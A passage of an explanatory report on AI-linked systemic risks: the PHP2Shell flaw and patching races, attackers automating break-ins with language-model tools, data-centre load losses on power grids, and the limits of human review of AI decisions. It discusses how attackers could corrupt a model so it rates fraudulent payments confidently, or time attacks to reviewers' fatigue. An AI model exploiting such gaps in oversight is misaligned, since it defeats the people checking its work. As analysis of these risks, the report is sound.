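Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that could not patch to disconnect their systems. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, and the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia also went offline for a time. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaw, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

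Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer receive regular updates. PHP's developers still published minimal patches for the unsupported versions 7.4 to 8.1, and some software distributors patched even older ones. But each owner had to know about the patch and install it.

The internet-scanning company Censys at first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations and later about 29 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Four weeks after the patch, more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). These counts could be wrong in either direction. A patched older version may keep its version number and still look vulnerable. Many administrators hid their version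 numbers after the announcement, so an unpatched server could drop out of the count.

The known damage is small for the number of servers exposed. Amazon described the flaws as widely exploited soon after the patch, but it was mostly referring to attempts. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in, then withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts (ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*). The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Investigators later found real victims, including a network affiliated with the US government, where an attacker got in through a firewall that ran PHP. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewall, attributes the intrusion to a Chinese-speaking attacker (Infosecurity Magazine's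 *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*). The published accounts don't establish whether AI helped that attacker.

One reason for the low success rate is memory randomisation, the automated diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said that most of the attack programs circulating in October could not reliably get past the randomisation, and that many of their makers had written them with AI. The number of victims may still rise, because the flaws can also expose passwords, and a thief may use a stolen password weeks after the owner has installed the patch.

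### phpAfterShell and the November repairs

PHP2Shell drew attention to PHP, which soon led to the discovery of more flaws. On 19 November PHP fixed seven others with the same severity score of 9.2 out of 10, according to Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws*. The security firm Depthfirst used AI to find one of them, phpAfterShell, which affects the files a website uses to remember visitors between pages. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability* (2026) reports that by 24 November there was no sign that anyone had used phpAfterShell in an attack.

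phpAfterShell and PHP2Shell both scored 9.2, but they are probably less alike than that suggests, because an attack through phpAfterShell needs several conditions to coincide. Still, phpAfterShell shows that ten weeks of work by some of the best-equipped researchers in the field had not removed all of PHP's serious flaws. Administrators who had worked through the night in October had to patch PHP again within a month.

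### More flaws and more automated attacks

The main public catalogue of software flaws gained 100,000 entries in the first 322 days of 2026. Its first 100,000 took eighteen and a half years, according to a researcher cited by The Blaze, so the average has risen from about 15 a day to about 310. AI cannot explain all of that rise, because there is also far more software than in 1999 and more organisations report flaws.

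Attackers have used only about 5 or 6% of known flaws, and Daniel sees no sign that the share is growing. At 310 new flaws a day, though, an unchanged share of 5.5% means that defenders must deal with about 17 more flaws that attackers will use every day. The share may fall if AI mostly finds flaws that attackers cannot reach. Since July, PHP's developers have dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unrepeatable reports, compared with 15 published flaws.

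In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) writes that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single October release. Microsoft bundles its patches so administrators don't have to install each one separately, but larger bundles change more code at once, which makes it harder to find the change responsible when something breaks.

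Attackers are also automating their work. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and government-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, a free tool in which a language model directs other software, to carry out several stages of a break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, they had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, energy, healthcare and other fields. Business Standard reports that ARTEX's makers had released it for authorised security testing.

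Three days later, Google said that attackers were using AI to scan software updates continuously, identify the flaws they repaired and build attacks on those flaws without human involvement. India's cyber response team has described a campaign of financial theft in which AI tools cut the time between the first break-in and the damage from days to a few hours. These warnings are good evidence that such tools are in use, but they don't include success rates, and the failed PHP attacks suggest that many automated attempts fail.

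### Install at once or wait

Goldstein used to let patches "bake in", waiting while other organisations found out whether a patch broke anything. He now thinks waiting is too risky for companies. There is still a reason to wait, however, because a faulty update can do more damage than an attack, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024.

Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a serious outage, and that chance halves with each day a company waits while others run the patch. Suppose also that the company considers an outage and a break-in equally bad. If its chance of a break-in while unpatched is 0.1% a day, it should wait four days, when its total risk is lowest, at about 0.5%. If that chance is 2% a day, it should install the patch immediately, because waiting four days would raise its total risk from 2% to about 8%.

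PHP's developers made a similar judgement about another flaw they announced on 23 October, which attackers could use only on servers with an unusual set-up. They left the fix for the regular November release and recommended changing one setting in the meantime, according to TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*.

Waiting to install a patch protects a company only if others install it first and find its faults. If everyone installs patches within the hour because they fear fast attackers, nobody gets a warning, and a faulty patch stops them all at once. Faster patching therefore replaces many separate break-ins with an occasional common-mode failure. Waiting also doesn't catch every fault. The one behind Microsoft's November outage took more than three months to appear, far longer than any sensible company would leave a serious flaw unpatched.

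### Whether AI-driven patching caused the November outages

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought AI was playing a role in the outages that began on 12 November. He argued that AI finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch them immediately, often all together, on systems that cannot cope with that pace. Two other explanations do not require AI to have caused the rush. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also pointed to patching, and to upgrades to old systems in general, and said the outages were not a cyberattack. Goldstein blames both routine work on live systems and companies that reward engineers for speed.

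The organisations' own explanations, mostly from the Los Angeles Times, give it little direct support:

| Outage | Stated cause | Support for the claim that AI-driven patching was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect in a fix from July, which heavy load exposed | Weak: a fix failed, but months after installation |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | Installation of a new router | None: this was an equipment upgrade |
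| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | Unclear: the bank did not say where the bug came from |
| Apple, 17 November | An unspecified internal update | Possible, if the update was an urgent security patch |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Weak: scheduled work is not an emergency response |
| Marriott, 17 November | No published cause | None either way |

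The air traffic failure fits Clayton's wider explanation. Microsoft's denial that AI tools caused its outage doesn't fully answer Warner, because a person could install a fix by hand for a flaw that AI had found. But nobody has shown that AI prompted such a fix, or the maintenance that reduced Microsoft's capacity that day. Goldstein also cites outages at Workday and United Airlines, and includes a disaster-recovery test, which is also routine work, among the causes.

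Warner could still be right about the overall trend. If one change in 10,000 causes a major outage, and companies go from 10,000 changes a month to 15,000 to fix flaws found by AI, major outages would rise from an average of one a month to 1.5. Investigators might not trace any of them to a rushed patch. Testing his claim would require companies to publish how many changes they made, how many of those were urgent security patches, and how often each kind caused an outage.

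Others inferred a shared cause from the timing. T.J. Marlin, who runs the technology company Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". How improbable it is depends on how common such outages are. If major outages happen independently at an average of one a week, the chance of at least one week in a year with six or more is about 3%. At an average of two a week, it is 58%. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first large one, so some of the later failures might have received little attention in a quieter month.

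### Why defenders might gain a lasting lead

One argument that AI-assisted bug finding favours defenders is that old flaws will run out. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy expects AI to uncover more long-lived bugs but thinks "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Developers can also search new code before they release it, when attackers don't have a copy.

A program's flaws run out only if developers remove them faster than they add new ones. If a program gains 100 serious flaws a year and its developers remove a fifth of the existing ones each year, the total settles at 500. If AI doubles the amount of new code, and the new flaws with it, the total rises to 1,000 unless developers also double the share they remove.

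A defender's search is most valuable when it finds the same flaws an attacker's would. Suppose each side's models find 100 flaws. If 80 are the same, fixing all the flaws the defenders found leaves the attackers with 20, but if only 20 are the same, it leaves them with 80. Similarity between models would therefore be an advantage here, although it is a weakness when one model checks another's work. PHP2Shell gives some reason for hope, since three groups found related problems within a month. But all three used GPT-5.6 Sol for at least part of the work, so their findings are little evidence of what an attacker with a different model would find.

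Defenders may also have better models. In *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron reports giving five models a working PHP2Shell attack and asking each to adapt it to an isolated test website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three freely downloadable models failed, one after more than 20 hours. Developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so criminals can use such models much more freely. The test covered only one task on one website, and any lead will last only until a downloadable model can do the same.

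### Why attackers might keep the advantage

The argument that AI-assisted bug finding favours attackers is that AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Calif reported a working attack on PHP 12 days after starting its audit. The fix came out 71 days later, and four weeks after that, more than half of the exposed servers still didn't have it. Some organisations have good reasons to delay, such as railways and energy companies, which often cannot switch a system off to install a patch, as Business Standard points out. Others have lost track of the server or of the supplier who set it up.

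Better models for defenders do not fix this, because no model can patch a server whose owner has forgotten it. They may make it worse. The PHP flaws had existed for years without a known attack, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the possibility that they were effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable. If attackers would never have found them, the search endangered millions of owners who are slow to patch, with no benefit. The attempt of 17 October is some evidence that attackers could have found the flaws themselves, unless it came from a leak. OpenAI accepts that the same abilities can help attackers develop their tools quickly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI detecta con IA dos fallas críticas de PHP* (2026).

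### What to measure

Comparing the time attackers need to exploit a flaw with the time users need to patch it helps show whether AI-assisted bug finding favours defenders. Researchers could combine the two times by adding up the days that each machine stays unpatched after a working attack exists. The number of flaws found is less informative and cannot settle the question, because both sides of the debate expect it to rise.

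If 50 million servers need a patch, operators patch half of the remaining ones every 28 days, and attackers have a working attack after five days, the total exposure is about 1.8 billion machine-days. Delaying the attack to day 30 would reduce it to about 1 billion. Patching half of the remaining servers every seven days would reduce it to about 0.3 billion, even with the attack still ready after five days. On these figures, defenders would gain more from faster patching than from keeping the best models away from attackers.

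Researchers would also need to count confirmed break-ins, because exposure does not always lead to harm, as the millions of failed PHP attacks show. They would also need to know how often attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, which should become rarer if defenders are ahead in finding flaws. Bridgewater's finding that such attacks have roughly doubled suggests otherwise, though few defenders had the newest models during the period it covers. If the number is still rising after software makers have routinely searched their own code with AI for a few years, it will be hard to maintain that defenders have a lasting advantage.

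## How AI data centres and power grids depend on each other

Data centres can share a weakness in their power equipment as well as their software. Many are close together and have similar protection against grid faults, so one fault can make them all stop drawing power at once.

### Where grid operators use AI

Data centres depend on the grid, and grid operators in turn use AI and cloud services to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, monitor equipment and advise staff.

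A faulty AI system could do more harm if it controls grid equipment than if it only advises operators. If a forecast is 3% too high when demand is 100 gigawatts (GW), operators schedule 3 GW too much generation, but they usually have hours to notice and correct it. A program that operated switches could cause an imbalance of that size in seconds. Much of the grid's fast control has been automatic for decades. Protective relays, for example, disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, but most follow fixed rules and don't use AI.

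There is little public evidence that AI controls live power grids. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid running. Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed a prototype in a control centre in China's Jiangsu province, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. Neither case shows that AI runs a large transmission grid without human approval. But utilities have little reason to publish such details, so AI may already do more than the public record suggests. The failure that Pendleton and colleagues fear, in which an AI-enabled control system cuts off the power, has not been documented.

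### Six short circuits in 82 seconds

The best-documented danger is the one that data centres pose to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, reconstructs an early example in its *Incident Review*.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment correctly switched the line off within 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, so equipment at each end automatically switches the line back on in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, so the repeated attempts brought the total to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 66 milliseconds or less and cut the voltage nearby to 25–40% of normal.

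When the voltage dips, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply immediately switches the site to backup power, usually from batteries, and returns it to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Data centre owners also told NERC about a scheme that counts dips and, after a set number (typically three within a minute), moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it.

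The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW, left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Utility equipment disconnected none of the lost load. The counting scheme and the line's reclosing sequence each worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together, which is close to what Perrow meant by a system accident.

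AI did not cause this event. Data centres that only stored email could have reacted the same way, and NERC does not say how much of the lost demand came from AI. AI's growth matters because it adds more and larger data centres.

### Why losing demand is dangerous

Power stations have to match demand from second to second. If demand suddenly falls, the generators receive more mechanical power than customers are using, and the surplus makes them spin faster. This raises the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America. At first the frequency rises by

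f₀ΔP/(2HS) hertz per second

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost demand and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy of their spinning parts could supply that capacity. If H is 4 seconds:

| Demand lost at once | Grid with 500 GW of running generators | Grid with 50 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 0.02 Hz per second | 0.2 Hz per second |
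| 3.8 GW | 0.06 Hz per second | 0.6 Hz per second |
| 10 GW | 0.15 Hz per second | 1.5 Hz per second |

The grid that covers most of eastern North America is closer to the first case, and Texas's separate grid is closer to the second. Power stations begin to reduce their output within seconds, which slows the rise in frequency. But generators disconnect automatically if the frequency goes too high, and if too many disconnect, the surplus of power becomes a shortage.

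Voltage is a more local problem. Heavy flows of power lower the voltage along a line, and operators connect devices called capacitor banks to raise it. When the flow suddenly drops, the voltage overshoots, which can damage equipment or make other customers disconnect.

In July 2024 the frequency peaked at only 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to lower it. NERC considered neither rise dangerous, but warned that larger losses of demand would increase the risk. It also warned that a large amount of demand returning at once could make frequency and voltage fall too low.

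### A loss two and a half times as large

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which resembled a common-mode failure. The event became a cascade when the voltage rose and a second group, using 1,099 MW, switched in response. Demand in PJM's area fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%. The two groups add up to slightly more, perhaps because some sites had already returned to grid power.

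PJM's operators restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow. In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. PJM (2026) asked regulators for new rules in November, saying such events had posed "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both descriptions can fit a near miss, but the second also supported PJM's request.

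The same area had lost about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, says the sites disconnect together because companies reused the same designs from site to site. Using more varied AI models in the data centres would not prevent this, because the monoculture is in the protective equipment.

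As far as the published accounts show, the sites kept computing on backup power. One fear is that a power failure will stop an AI service and that losing the service will make the power failure worse, in a loop like the one in Buldyrev's model. That did not happen in these events, which disturbed the grid without stopping the computers. They do not show what would happen if a blackout outlasted the generators.

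### Warnings and rules

NERC (2026) told its board that grid planners' studies had not predicted the losses. After an alert in September 2025, NERC asked utilities and grid operators how they dealt with large computing sites. Their models could not predict how 77% of the 33,282 MW of data-centre demand NERC examined would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

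On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its third ever alert at the highest level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions, including collecting backup equipment settings and installing recorders. Recipients had to report their progress but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions.

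On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to propose binding standards by the end of the year. The commission said in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) that the problem needed more certainty than voluntary timelines could provide. The record loss in Virginia came six days after the order. NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

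NERC's first standards will not set minimum requirements for "ride-through" (staying connected during a brief disturbance). PJM expects those requirements in 2027. PJM's own proposal would require ride-through from new sites of 50 MW or more from January 2027 and give existing ones a year to comply. Texas approved ride-through rules in July 2026 that took effect on 1 August.

NERC's draft criteria in May covered sites of 20 MW or more, but the standards that passed its final ballot in October apply only from 50 MW, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. The higher threshold spares small operators the expense of complying. But a hundred 40 MW sites with the same settings could together remove 4,000 MW of load, more than the grid lost in July 2026.

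### Power swings from AI training

AI training can also disturb a grid during normal operation. Thousands of GPUs calculate in step, pause to exchange results and calculate again. During a pause, the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). These swings add up if most of a site's GPUs are working on one job, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explains.

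*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that the power demand of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW. This is less than 2% of the demand lost in July 2026, but the swings could still matter because of their timing. Measured swings repeat at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds. Large grids have natural oscillations in a similar range, in which generators in one region swing against those in another. Small changes in demand at the right moments can make these oscillations grow.

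The power swing's component at the frequency at which it repeats has an amplitude of (2/π)ΔP sin(πd), where ΔP is the full swing and d is the share of time spent calculating. With d at 0.8, that is about 25 MW. In the simplest model of an oscillation, a power variation exactly at the natural frequency has 1/(2ζ) times the effect of a constant change of the same size, where ζ measures how quickly the oscillation dies away. If ζ is 0.05, the 25 MW component has the effect of a constant 250 MW change. The effect is much smaller if the frequency is slightly above or below the natural frequency.

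*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses models of data centres and the grid to examine how AI workloads can cause power oscillations. On real grids, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" involving large computing sites, but does not attribute them to AI training in particular. Measurements inside data centres vary. In one training run, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) found steady power use while the model was training and sharp drops when the system saved its progress. The risk of oscillations therefore probably depends on the job and on how the operator runs it.

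Operators can smooth the swings by giving GPUs useless calculations during the pauses. For the 100,000 GPUs above, filling every pause completely would raise average power use by about 13 MW, or a fifth. *EasyRider* proposes giving each rack of computers a power supply that spreads each change in power draw over tens of seconds, and a prototype has been built.

### How an attacker could use the link

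Security researchers have argued for more than a decade that someone who controls enough electricity demand could disturb a grid by switching that demand on and off. Most of this work relies on simulations, often of household appliances. Data centres concentrate the same amount of demand in far fewer places. An intruder who controlled the software that schedules a large site's work, or the power equipment at many sites, might deliberately cause the kind of grid disturbance that has so far resulted from faults.

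No attack of this kind appears to be publicly documented. NERC and PJM trace the losses of demand in July 2024 and July 2026 to failed equipment. Attackers have caused blackouts by taking over conventional grid controls, as in Ukraine in 2015, but those attacks did not involve data centres or AI. The accidents show that a large loss of demand is possible, but they provide little evidence of how hard it would be for an attacker to cause one. An attacker would also have to overcome the grid's reserves, which were sufficient both times.

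### Data centres that steady the grid

A data centre's own generators could make a grid more stable. If a power station fails on a hot evening, the data centre can relieve the shortage by switching to its generators on request. Much AI training can also be postponed, unlike a hospital's use of power.

Ayse Coskun, Philip Colangelo and colleagues tested this in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025 with 256 GPUs in a commercial data centre. Their software slowed or paused less urgent jobs, which cut the GPUs' power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while the remaining work stayed within agreed limits on delay. The trial needed no batteries or new hardware, but it was tiny. At the H100's power use in the calculation above, 256 GPUs would draw about 0.2 MW. Emerald AI, the company that developed the software, has a commercial interest in the result.

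A three-hour reduction in demand also solves a different problem from the one in Virginia. Software that lowers demand over several minutes can help with a shortage on a summer evening, but it does not stop a site from disconnecting during a 60-millisecond voltage dip. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) considers a much faster response, adjusting training workloads to keep the grid stable just after a fault.

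Regulators are already encouraging flexible electricity use. FERC asked six regional grid operators to consider special terms for customers that can reduce their use on request, and all six have filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Savalia supports such arrangements but thinks that while data centres still disconnect without warning, they will struggle to sell flexibility to grid operators. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argues that its members also help by encouraging investment in new power stations, and that rules should not single out one industry.

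### What to test and disclose

In its May alert, NERC recommends testing a new site, where possible, by raising and lowering its voltage by at least 10% with the computers running. This would catch some badly chosen settings, but in July 2024 the voltage dipped by 60% to 75% six times in a row, and a site that passed the test could still disconnect during such an event. Savalia therefore wants tests that copy real disturbances. He also asks utilities to publish their lines' reclosing sequences, which data-centre engineers need to know to coordinate with them.

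Under guidance in Texas, planners who are unsure of a site's settings should assume that it disconnects if the voltage falls below 75% for 20 milliseconds and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Applied to July 2024, this rule would have disconnected every such site at the first voltage dip, but most of the lasting loss came at the third.

To show how often a fault leads to a large loss, grid operators would also need to publish the faults that did not. The Virginia area had three losses of 1,500 MW or more in about two years. If 300 similar faults occurred near data centres in that time, about one in 100 led to such a loss, but if only ten occurred, nearly one in three did.

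To capture 3 Hz swings in power demand from AI training, recorders would have to take more than six readings a second. A company could then slightly change the length of its training cycle while the grid operator monitored the grid's oscillation. If the oscillation's frequency changed at the same moment, training would almost certainly be causing it.

A grid operator could test its dependence on AI by running its control room for a day without AI or outside cloud services, first in a simulator and then on a quiet day with staff ready to restore those services. It could also list every AI output that takes effect without human approval, and check whether the data centres behind those services draw power from the grid they help to run.

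## Whether people can still check automated decisions

Human approval of AI outputs protects people only if the person giving it can recognise a bad decision. An operator who lists every output that takes effect without approval may therefore be too confident about the rest. Reviewers can miss bad decisions because they have too little time, trust the machine too much, have lost the necessary skills or have too little information. These problems need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, for instance, gives each of them more time but does not help a reviewer whose screen shows false data.

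### Eighty-three hours of checking a day

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each. The checking would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people could do working eight hours each without a break. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they still miss 50 errors a day.

Reviewers also reject some correct decisions. If they wrongly reject 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 99 errors while removing 50. On these figures, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers wrongly reject fewer than about one correct decision in 200. Review can still be worthwhile at a higher rate, because delaying an honest payment usually costs less than losing one to a thief.

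Some decisions take far more than 30 seconds. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those who could not, a difference that may be due to chance. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day at 519 seconds each would occupy about 180 full-time reviewers.

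An organisation can reduce the work of reviewing by checking only a sample of decisions. Reviewing a random tenth takes about eight hours, and reviewers who catch half the errors they see will stop five of the 100 in total. If the software instead selects the tenth with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 60 of the errors, reviewers will stop 30 in the same time. This works well against ordinary mistakes, but not against an attacker who has made the model assign high confidence to fraudulent payments. Adding a small random sample gives reviewers some chance of finding those payments.

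The share of errors that reviewers catch also changes during the day. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to notice a machine's errors when the machine has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in the first six hours of a shift and 20% in the last two, they catch half overall. An attacker who knows this can wait for the last two hours, when reviewers miss 80% of errors.

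### Following advice that people know to be unreliable

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that they had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

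The students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced most of the events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
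| Wrong recommendations followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall, so using it was reasonable. They handled about 94% of the ordinary events correctly, compared with 82% for students without it. On the 12 events where the aid failed, they handled only 47% correctly, compared with 99%. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on about a fifth of events. An attacker may need to cause only one failure, if it comes at the right moment.

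Afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid had given correct advice 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain their errors. People can apparently follow a machine they consider fallible, and a warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore not change what they do.

Wrong automated advice can also mislead professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, so the experiment measured how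 doctors respond to advice they attribute to AI.

*Black Box Warning* cites evidence that clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and that 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a systematic review which found that incorrect advice from medical software leads to errors, and that the effect depends on how the software presents the advice and how much effort checking takes.

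Experiments with current language models give similar results. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included judging its output critically. Half were offered ChatGPT's advice unaltered, and the other half were offered advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

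*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of the difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower.

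This figure probably overstates automation bias, because the comparison group received good advice. A physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely might also have scored lower than one it had helped. The researchers would have needed a third group without ChatGPT to separate the harm of bad advice from the lack of good advice.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a more encouraging trial, in which cardiologists reported that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant invented details. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified these details, and the combination made fewer errors overall. However, the invented details were not designed to deceive cardiologists, who often described them as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

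### Whether people and AI do better together

Human review improves decisions only if a person and an AI system together do better than the AI system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a decision.

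The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. One study in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks, with these shares of correct answers:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human review becomes less useful on average as AI improves, and companies will tend to automate the tasks that AI already does better than people.

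Almost none of those experiments used modern generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 newer papers, nearly all absent from the first. People working with generative AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 36th percentile of results from the better performer working alone.

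AI agents did most of the work for this second analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues audited 30 papers at each stage to check it. Even if an audit of 30 papers found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. An agent from a different model family also checked a larger sample, but the researchers acknowledge that different families may make similar errors.

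Individual trials show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

These experiments all tested AI that was working normally, and their averages give every error equal weight. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on normal days might still be worth having during an attack. Suppose an AI system makes 95% of decisions correctly by itself and 93% with a reviewer, but during an attack these figures fall to 40% and 70%. If every error does the same harm, the reviewer is worth having only if attacks occur on at least one day in 16. If an error during an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, one day of attack in four years is enough. The experiments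 did not measure how reviewers perform when someone has corrupted the AI, so an organisation cannot use them to work out which case it is in.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Some of the most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system was introduced and 648 from the three months after.

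The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. But busier doctors may have worked faster, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been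 randomly assigned to that group. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall.

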